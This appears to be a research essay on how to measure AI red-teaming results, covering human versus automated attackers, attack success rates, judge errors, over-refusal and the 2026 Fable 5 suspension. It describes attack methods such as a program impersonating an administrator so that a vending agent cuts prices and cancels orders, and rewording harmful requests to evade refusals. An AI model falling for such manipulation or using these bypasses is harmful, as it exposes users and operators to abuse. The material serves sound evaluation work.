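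This example suggests that people are better at inventing attacks and that programs are better at developing them. Contestants had the idea first, but their attempts with it succeeded 4.3% of the time across all models. OpenAI reports that success rates for GPT-Red's versions reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1. The two figures come from different tasks, and the first includes every failed attempt, so they don't measure how much GPT-Red improved the technique.

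GPT-Red has also succeeded with ordinary social engineering. OpenAI let it practise on a simulation, then set it against an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. By posing as a trusted administrator, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also achieved its other two goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's order. This shows that a program can carry an attack over from a simulation to a working system, but a person might also have succeeded, since pretending to be in charge is an old trick.

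### People who use programs

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attempts at 30 challenges, such as extracting a secret from a model. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a platform run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6%.

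These are all human attackers, some of whom wrote programs to help them. Users chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been more skilled or determined to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also warn that people tend to automate the harder challenges, but that doesn't seem to have affected the comparison much. The manual success rate still averages about 48% when challenges are weighted by how often users automated them.

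Persistence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 requests, while manual sessions averaged 8. If each request independently had a 2% chance of success, which is about the overall rate, a session of eight requests would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and a session of 472 almost always would. The classification adds to the problem because its first step labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure.

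Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated search. Their results don't directly support this, since users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. But users counted as mixed only if they had at least two sessions on a challenge, so the mixed group excludes anyone who solved it in the first session. The recommendation may still be right, but to test it, researchers would have to assign the methods at random.

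### What a fair trial would look like

A fair trial would give people and programs the same targets, with the same settings, in scenarios that are new to both. Both would see the same information after each attempt. If a program has trained against a developer's models, the people should also get time to practise on those models, or the target should come from a different developer.

Equal effort is harder to define. A limit on messages favours people, who can think for an hour before sending one, while a limit on hours favours programs. The trial could record the messages, hours and cost for every success, then report how the success rate rises with each. Pay also affects which successes people pursue. Zou and colleagues' contest rewarded the number and speed of successes, which encourages people to collect easy ones, whereas the shared bounty OpenAI offered its paid attackers favours hard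 ones.

The trial should also compare one person with one run of the program, and a group of people with the same number of runs. Suppose that $n$ people attempt a scenario separately and $s$ of them succeed. The chance that a random group of $k$ of them includes at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 3 of 20 people succeed, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one of them is 15% for a group of one, 60% for a group of five and 100% for all 20. The same calculation works for repeated runs of a program.

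When only a person breaks a scenario, the difference may be due to chance. If a person and a program each had an independent 50% chance of success in every scenario, the person would succeed where the program failed in about 25% of them, even though neither could do anything the other couldn't. Running the program several times on each scenario would show which ones it consistently fails to break.

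Each successful attack also needs to be rerun several times, because many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models they had originally worked against. Judges should not know whether a person or a program wrote an attack. Separate raters, also unaware of its origin, could decide whether the attack belongs to a known family or a new one.

Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one takes about 95 independent assignments on each side, by the formula used above for mapping. The trial would need more, because results from the same person or scenario are not independent.

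A second stage would directly test whether people invent attacks that the program misses. The developer would train the target to resist the program's successful attacks, then have new people and new runs of the program attack it. Misses would be any kinds of attack that still worked for people but that the program never tried.

### The effect on the people who do it

Red-teamers who work on abuse or violence have to imagine harmful material and then read what the model writes. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push to automate this work with the automation of content moderation, and argues that automation should complement human judgement and protect red-teamers' expertise and well-being.

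Automated attackers could do much of the writing, but people would still have to read some of the exchanges to check the judge's verdicts. People who only check verdicts may also get worse at inventing attacks for lack of practice. Researchers running a trial could let participants decline distressing subjects, limit the hours they spend on the rest, and regularly ask them how the work affects them.

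## How can attack results be compared between models?

Suppose one tester reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% for one assistant, and another tester reports 20% for a second. The second assistant may be easier to attack, but its tester may also have used milder goals, a larger attack budget, a stronger attacker or a more lenient judge. One tester may have tested a bare model, and the other a finished product with its system prompt and filters. One may have reported the share of attempts that succeeded, and the other the share of goals achieved at least once. Any of these differences could produce the gap even if both had tested the same model.

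The gap between two models also depends on who chooses the attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous subject. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Grok did worse in both tests, with 3.5 times as many universal combinations as Gemini in the random test and 1.7 times as many in the expert test.

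### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that two ASRs are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity). To define that probability, the tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker may know and what resources the attacker may use.

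Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 scored one attack on many more replies than the other. Generation exploitation, which samples many replies under different settings, had an ASR of 89%, based on the most promising of 392 replies to each request. GCG had an ASR of 31%, based on a single reply to each request. If a plain request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of getting at least one in 392 tries is 98%. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using the texts it produced during its search.

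When they reran part of the experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate at which at least one of 49 replies succeeded rose as the settings made the model's output more random. In another test, they sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random output, and achieved the goals of 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had achieved 88% on the same requests, although with a different judge.

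Some of those 160 requests were also poor tests of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly would not break it in two. A high ASR on such a list partly reflects how harmless the requests are. Susceptibility profiles have the same problem, because a model may look weaker on one subject only because the test's requests on that subject were milder.

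Two models can sometimes be validly compared using different test procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different materials but the same definition of toxicity. By the same reasoning, an adaptive attacker can send different texts to each model and still produce comparable results, as long as the goals, the attacker's resources and the definition of success match. Using the same procedure on both models doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, since one developer may have trained its model on the test's questions.

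Another approach is to compare each model's scores with and without attacks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that does this, using the same criteria for both scores. This removes some differences between tests, but the size of the change can mislead on its own. A model whose rate of harmful answers rises from 40% to 45% under attack changes less than one whose rate rises from 1% to 10%, yet it is far less safe. Testers should therefore publish the rates with and without attacks.

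### How judge errors distort the rates

Suppose that 2% of attacks really succeed, and that the judge identifies 90% of the successes but also counts 3% of the failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, the judge identifies 18 of the 20 successes and miscounts about 29 of the 980 failures. The tester reports an ASR of 4.7%, and 62% of the reported successes are false.

If $p$ is the true success rate, $s$ the share of successes that the judge catches, and $e$ the share of failures it wrongly flags, then

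$$\text{measured ASR} = s\,p + e\,(1-p) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - e}{s - e}$$

The second formula recovers the true 2% only if the tester knows the error rates very precisely. A tester who believed that $e$ was 4% would get a corrected rate of 0.9%, and one who believed it was 2% would get 3.1%. To estimate $e$ to within one percentage point, the tester would need to check about 1,100 failures by hand. When successes are rare, having people read the 47 flagged replies takes much less work, and it would find 18 of the 20 real successes.

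Errors of this kind have a long history in jailbreak research. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reported that automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six newer judging methods on replies that people had labelled. On one set of 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, the JailbreakBench judging method classified 85.5% correctly, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real.

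Mu's figures imply that it found about 55 of the 73 real successes and added about 30 false ones. It would therefore report an ASR of 26%, fairly close to the true 22%, because the missed successes partly cancelled the false ones. They would not cancel on a more robust model, where the same error rates would turn a true ASR of 2% into a reported 13%. Outright refusals are easier to judge, so including them would lower that figure. The best of the six methods wrongly counted 3.9% of failures on this set as successes.

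Judge errors distort a comparison most when they differ between models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the expected measured ASR is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

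*MultiBreak* (2026) provides some evidence of this, since its GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking, as Franco's vote thresholds did for two of Anthropic's models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a larger reversal, in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%.

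Papers sometimes defend a judge by pointing out that people disagree too. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 90% of replies, while pairs of experts agreed on only 82%. The judge is probably about as reliable as one expert, not better. A majority vote is steadier than a single opinion, and if pairs agree 82% of the time, the average expert agrees with the majority about 91% of the time, partly because the majority includes that expert's own vote.

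Neither a large sample nor a second judge with the same bias removes these errors. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that, in a check of 500 replies, the judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. The paper concludes that its success rates are upper bounds and that its defence is, if anything, better than it looks. The first conclusion is reasonable for replies like those in the sample. The second also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence, which may not be true if the defence changes how the model words its refusals.

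### Success against the number of attempts

Even with a perfect judge, comparing success rates at only one number of attempts can mislead readers about which model is safer. Suppose attackers achieve 1% of their goals on model A and 5% on model B with one attempt, but 60% on A and 20% on B with 100 attempts.

The two curves must cross somewhere between one attempt and 100, at a point that depends on how the chance of success varies between goals. In one simple case that fits the figures, each attempt on model A has a 1.14% chance of success on 88% of the goals and no chance on the rest, while each attempt on model B has a 25% chance on 20% of the goals and no chance on the rest.

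| Attempts per goal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 22 | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| 23 | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 60% | 20% |

Model A is safer against people who try once or twice, but model B is safer against people who persist. If the developer can reliably stop attackers before their twentieth attempt, for instance by closing their accounts, model A is the better choice. But attackers can open new accounts, and anyone who can download a model can try as often as they like.

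The choice also depends on the numbers of casual and persistent attackers. Suppose that 1,000 casual attackers each try a goal once and $m$ persistent attackers each try one 100 times. On average, $10 + 0.6m$ attackers succeed against model A and $50 + 0.2m$ against model B. The totals are equal when $m$ is 100, so model B is safer if there is more than one persistent attacker for every ten casual ones. If the persistent attackers also pursue the most harmful goals, B becomes the better choice at a lower ratio of persistent to casual attackers.

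False successes build up along such a curve, as they do when a program fills a grid of attacks, so people need to confirm the first success on each goal.

### Attackers who give up

Testers can also measure how long attackers take to succeed, but some attackers stop before succeeding. Statisticians call these attackers' times censored, because the tester knows only that success would have taken longer than the time spent.

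Suppose that ten people attack a model for up to eight hours. Two succeed after one hour, four give up after two hours, two succeed after three, and the last two are still failing at eight. Counting everyone who gave up as a failure gives a success rate of 40%. Leaving them out gives 67%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial, counts people only for as long as they take part:

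$$\hat{F}(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $\hat{F}(t)$ is the estimated share of attackers who would succeed by time $t$, $d_j$ is the number who succeed at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number still trying just before then. In the example, this gives $1 - (1 - 2/10)(1 - 2/4)$, or 60%.

The method assumes that attackers who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who continued. Attackers often stop because they are getting nowhere, in which case 60% is too high. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how many of the four who gave up would have succeeded. Paying people to continue for the full eight hours would narrow the range.

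An average that counts only successful attacks is particularly misleading. For example, in Nasr and colleagues' searches against GPT-5 mini with Spotlighting, the successful searches took a median of 73.5 queries, but only 47% succeeded. The median over all searches was above the 800-query limit.

### Computation and money

Two attacks with the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead plot the attack success rate against the computation used. They compare this to the "work factor" in cryptography, which is the effort needed to break a cipher. They also report how much computation an attack needs to achieve half of its goals.

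On one version of the open model Tulu 3, the iterative method PAIR achieved 75% of goals within ten steps, compared with 67% for randomly chosen templates. But PAIR needed about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per goal to reach a 50% success rate, while the templates needed only 41 trillion. An attacker with little computing power would do better with the templates.

This measure can also rank models differently depending on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. PAIR needed 43% more computation to reach 50% on the safety-trained version. GCG reached 50% on that version but never on the original, so the extra training seems to have helped against PAIR and hurt against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the required computation as infinite when an attack never reaches 50%, but "more than the budget" would be more accurate with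 a limit of ten steps.

Counting operations also makes large models look robust. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. But each step takes about 14 times as much computation on the larger model because of its size, so most of the increase would appear even if the attack succeeded on both models after the same number of steps. Someone attacking a commercial service pays the company's prices, so money may be a better measure there.

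Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they correctly treat those results as censored and give a statistical lower bound on the cost. The summary's claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold probably relies on these bounds, since the costs for Grok and Gemini differ by less than a factor of five. The bounds apply only to this kind of search, which combined prewritten techniques and did not revise attacks based on the target's replies.

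### Expert hours to a general bypass

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works across a range of malicious requests. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and over seven hours for the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

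The figures are correct, but they describe two systems and don't establish a general trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk covering the same results, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He reports attack times of about 30 minutes and five hours for recent models from different companies. Attacks on one model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Differences between companies and subjects can therefore be nearly as large as the reported improvement.

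The two times also cover different work. The experts broke the first system with a published attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing it. For the second system, they had to invent a new attack. Having to do so is an obstacle for attackers, but publishing the new attack could cut the time to minutes until the developer fixed the weakness.

The "40-fold" figure is also much too precise, because chance affects how long each attack takes. If each time comes from one attempt, and an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour of work, two equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. Under the same assumptions about attempts, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to over 1,600. The second system was still very probably harder to break, especially since the public attack was no longer enough.

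According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute later took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The subject was different from that of the earlier seven-hour result, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped. Davies also expects attackers to develop better methods as defences improve, so an hour of expert work may achieve more in 2026 than it did in 2025.

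The institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's safety document. Timm and colleagues found none on the same model in 1,500 combinations. OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks by then, and the two teams may have defined "universal" differently. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a lower bound from one kind of search as the effort a skilled attacker would need.

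### How harmful the answers are

A success rate counts a vague answer the same as a complete set of instructions. The StrongREJECT judge instead scores how much useful information the reply provides. This matters because jailbreaks that get past safety training often make the model less capable, as the 2024 StrongREJECT paper found. For example, a model may comply with a request in a strange encoding but give a useless answer.

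A usefulness score can make a model's safeguards look strong when the model is willing to help but knows little chemistry. The score is suited to estimating how much harm a model could do today, but a developer studying refusals also needs the rate of willing answers. The UK AI Security Institute partly addresses this problem by counting a universal jailbreak as strong only if it produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

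### Repeating an adaptive test

A fixed list is easy to send again, but an adaptive attack may go differently each time, because a small change in the target's first reply can change the rest of the conversation. Developers may also update the target or withdraw the attacker model, and human attackers remember what worked last time. Replaying saved messages doesn't solve the problem, because it turns the attack into a fixed list. About a third of Jain and colleagues' replays failed even on the original model.

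A second team can therefore expect to reproduce the distribution of results but not the individual conversations. This requires several independent runs of the whole attack, and a report of how much they varied. Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten runs for each combination of model, attack and benchmark. The other team also needs to know:

- the exact version of the target, the test dates, the system prompt, the sampling settings and any filters;
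- the goals and how the testers chose them;
- the attacker model or the experience of the human attackers, their instructions, and what they could see after each attempt;
- the limits on attempts, time and money, and the rule for stopping;
- the judge's version and instructions, with its error rates for each target and type of attack;
- the order, cost and verdict of every attempt, including the failures.

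A record of individual attempts is especially useful because others can use it to recalculate the attack success rate for a smaller budget or a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records lacked this detail. Since working attacks could help criminals, testers can publish the verdicts and costs without the texts. Timm and colleagues shared the full transcripts privately with the companies whose models they tested.

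### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Testers therefore also need to measure how often each model refuses harmless requests, using the same version, system prompt and filters as in the attack test. Some of these requests should resemble the forbidden ones, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose, because almost any model will answer a plainly harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. Blank replies should count as refusals.

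A small change in how often a model refuses harmless requests can affect far more people than the attacks do. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. One version of its model has an attack success rate of 2% and refuses 1% of harmless requests. A stricter version has an attack success rate of 1% but refuses 5% of harmless requests. It prevents one more attack from succeeding and refuses about 40,000 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the attack could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not if it produces an insult.

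Judges can also be less reliable at assessing refusals of harmless requests than at assessing unsafe answers. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers checked a sample of verdicts by hand and agreed with the judge on 91% of those about unsafe answers but only 79% of those about refusals of harmless requests. They chose difficult cases, so both figures probably understate the judge's usual accuracy. A partial answer with a long warning is hard to classify, so testers need to decide before the test whether it counts as help.

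## What are fixed lists still good for, and how are the two tests combined?

A fixed list is most useful when it is new. As it ages, developers train their models against its attacks or similar ones, and the attacks succeed too rarely to distinguish one model from another. A list is still the easiest way to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness, so developers that run adaptive attacks keep using lists too.

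### How a list loses its value

An attack usually gets onto a list because it worked on an earlier model. None of the successful attacks from the late-2025 contest worked on GPT-5.6, so a tester who used only those attacks would not have found that new attacks from GPT-Red could still occasionally break the model.

Developers also train models on the kinds of attacks they later test them against. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, IBM researchers trained two small models to act only on instructions that a command explicitly refers to, and to treat everything else as material to read. The training data included 130,000 examples of prompt injection, which the paper calls the counterpart of its evaluation. On a benchmark that plants instructions in ordinary text, the attack success rate was 0.1% for the smaller model and 0.02% for the larger, compared with 100% and 96.3% for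 conventionally trained models of the same sizes. When the instructions were planted in the output of an agent's tools, the rates for the new models were 5.6% and 3.1%.

Training a model on the attacks it should stop is fine, but a test that resembles the training data can't show whether the model learned a general rule or only learned to recognise a family of attacks. The IBM researchers think the models learned the rule, and they may be right. Their separate red-teaming exercise is a better check, although most of it also started from old material. A program expanded 808 prompts from five existing datasets into the 15,000 attacks, changing the wording but keeping many of the goals.

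Models can also learn to refuse requests that contain particular words. *Intent Laundering* examines three well-known datasets of harmful requests, which are often worded in such openly sinister terms that few real attackers would use them. The researchers removed the loaded phrases, tried to keep the intent and every relevant detail, and sent both the original and reworded requests to ten models.

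| Dataset | Average ASR, original wording | Average ASR, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Rewrites that accidentally made requests harmless are unlikely to explain these results. Even if a fifth of the AdvBench rewrites had lost their harmful content and all of those had counted as successes, the ASR on the rest would still be about 84%. Most of the refusals must have depended on the loaded wording. *Intent Laundering* also presents evidence that similar phrases affect developers' internal safety tests and training methods, so keeping a list private doesn't solve the problem.

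Filters have the same weakness. On Gemini, the detector PIGuard always stopped AgentDojo's fixed attack template but failed against most of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive searches. This result is consistent with a filter that had learned to recognize known attacks, although the search program also benefited from making many attempts.

A fixed list can measure little once attack success rates are near zero. By the formula for comparing two rates, distinguishing a true success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.02% would take about 14,700 prompts for each model. GPT-5 mini already resisted 98% to 99% of attacks in a password-guarding test before Guo and colleagues trained it, which left almost no room to detect an improvement. After the training, OpenAI's internal list of prompt injections couldn't detect any further improvement either.

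### What a list can still do

A list is better than an adaptive attacker at detecting small changes between two versions of a model, because both versions receive the same texts. Suppose that a list of 1,000 attacks succeeds 50 times against the old version and 70 times against the new one. If the two versions had received different attacks, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But suppose that 45 of the texts work on both versions, 5 work only on the old one and 25 only on the new one. The 45 shared successes carry no information about the change, and the tester can compare the other two numbers directly:

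$$z = \frac{c - b}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{25 - 5}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 3.7$$

Here $b$ is the number of texts that work only on the old version and $c$ is the number that work only on the new one. If the update had made no difference, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 3,000 tests. The tester can also look for what the 25 texts have in common. If they are all variants of one template, they reveal only one new weakness, and the tester should count families of attacks instead of texts.

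Guo and colleagues' results include this kind of detail. On saved conversations, their training raised GPT-5 mini's robustness by 11 or 12 points when the user's instructions conflicted with those of the operator or the application developer, but robustness stayed at 86% when the developer's instructions conflicted with the operator's. An overall average would have hidden the lack of improvement on conflicts between developer and operator.

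Lists of harmless requests are equally important for choosing between versions. Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the examples meant to discourage needless refusals. It did slightly better on safety and on attacks, where its average robustness was 95.7% instead of 94.1%. But its helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, so a company that ran only attack lists would have picked the worse product.

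Fixed lists also cover attacks that people copy from the internet. When the UK AI Security Institute's experts broke one leading system in ten minutes, they used a published attack, so a list containing that attack could have revealed the weakness without experts. A list could just as easily include the claims of ownership in the Talos logs. Testers can run a list on any model for the price of the queries, and another team can check the result.

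If the judge is right, a successful attack from a list proves that the model has a weakness. An attacker with that list could therefore achieve at least the share of goals achieved in the test, but a typical attacker may achieve less. For instance, attacks from OpenAI's internal list succeeded more often against the untrained GPT-5 mini than paid attackers did.

| Result on a fixed list | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
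|---|---|---|
| Few successes with plain harmful requests | The model refuses these requests as worded | It would refuse them in other words |
| Few successes with published jailbreaks | Most people who copy these texts will fail | People who write their own will fail |
| Fewer successes than on the previous version | The update removed some of the listed weaknesses | The update added no others |
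| Fewer successes than on a competitor's model | The model resists these texts better | It is harder to attack in general |

### Lists from recent contests

Testers can replace outdated texts in a fixed list with attacks that worked recently, and contests supply thousands of them. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat robust models transfer best to other models, so a list made mostly of attacks that beat easy targets would be out of date from the start. But attacks that beat the most robust models are rare, so a list built only from them would be short.

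A few people write most of a contest's attacks, so testers should take only one or two from each group of near-identical attacks. Otherwise, one person's favourite trick could dominate the score.

Keeping only the attacks that succeeded once can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose that contestants submit 1,000 texts, each with a 10% chance of working whenever somebody sends it. About 100 of them succeed once and go onto the list. If a tester sends those 100 to the same model again, only about 10 will work. A tester who assumed that all 100 would work again would mistake this drop for a 90-point improvement. To avoid this error, the tester has to send the list to both the original model and the new version and compare the results.

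Publication also lets developers train on the attack texts. A contest organiser could divide the attack families at random, publish half and keep the rest private. If the published half later succeeds 1% of the time on a new model and the private half 6%, the developer has probably blocked the published attacks without fixing the weaknesses behind them. The private half won't stay private forever, because the tester has to send it to the developer's servers to run the test.

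OpenAI has a way to make new lists cheaply, without a contest. Guo and colleagues ran their automated attacker against a separate checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), on tasks excluded from the training data, and kept the resulting texts as a fixed list. Because the attacker adapted to that checkpoint, the texts may be less effective against later ones.

### How developers combine the tests

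In the same study, OpenAI used its fixed lists to measure progress across many kinds of conflict, then used adaptive attackers to look for what the lists had missed. The paid attackers made about 34,000 attempts in total.

For a major release, companies add outside testers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026. None found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, though the UK institute reportedly found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

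Anthropic's statement gives no number of attempts and no success rate for narrower attacks, but the hours alone allow a rough estimate. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

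If the total was 3,000 hours, the testing would not rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of expert work. A thousand equally skilled attackers working an hour a day would put in 1,000 hours on the first day. This is only an illustration, because few attackers are that skilled and much of the testing may have had other aims. But it supports Anthropic's prediction that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

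Companies therefore continue testing after release. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. It also runs a programme for people who think they have found a jailbreak related to cyberattacks. The programme is on HackerOne, a platform through which outside researchers report security flaws. Programmes like this can bring in ideas that no hired tester had. They can't produce a success rate, because nobody reports the attempts that failed, and a month with few reports may mean only that few people were trying.

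### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold both from all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

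The order followed a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico's reporting, says that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy raised concerns with the White House two days after the release. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, then reportedly gave it 90 minutes. One source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

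Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic said on June 12 that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and all eight of the other models it names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is the right comparison for measuring what an attacker gained from the reported results, but it doesn't show how far the technique could have gone. To test that, Anthropic would have to use the technique on software with flaws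 that only its strongest models can find. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and has an obvious interest in the outcome.

Anthropic described the incident as routine defensive work, which fits the search for flaws better than the exploit. In a later list of what Fable's filters should block, Anthropic classed finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, but put exploit development in a high-risk category that the filters should stop. In Franco's tests, no attack on Fable 5 had succeeded in that subject. The incident involved different requests, but it illustrates how a large set of attacks can miss a simple approach.

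The government's stated reasons concerned who might use the models and how Anthropic had responded to the vulnerabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to the company noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's account of the letter, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, says that Lutnick cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing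 with the vulnerabilities. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it with the company.

Both sides agreed that a bypass existed but disagreed about whether a narrow one justified withdrawing a product. Anthropic said that holding the whole industry to that standard would halt new releases, since every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it. If so, that testing had not produced an agreed rule for which failures would stop a release.

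The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

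The 99% is a fixed-list result. It is good evidence that the repair works on the reported technique, but it doesn't measure how often attackers would succeed if they changed the technique in response to the new filter. It may also overstate what the repair achieved for users as a whole, because requests to Fable that the filter blocks go to Opus 4.8 instead, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

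Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models to test them and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. An opinion article in Mint, *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque*, complains that the terms of the agreement remain largely unknown.

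### Ranking a jailbreak by severity

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different attacks it works for;
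- how little effort and skill it takes to use;
- how easily somebody could find or obtain it.

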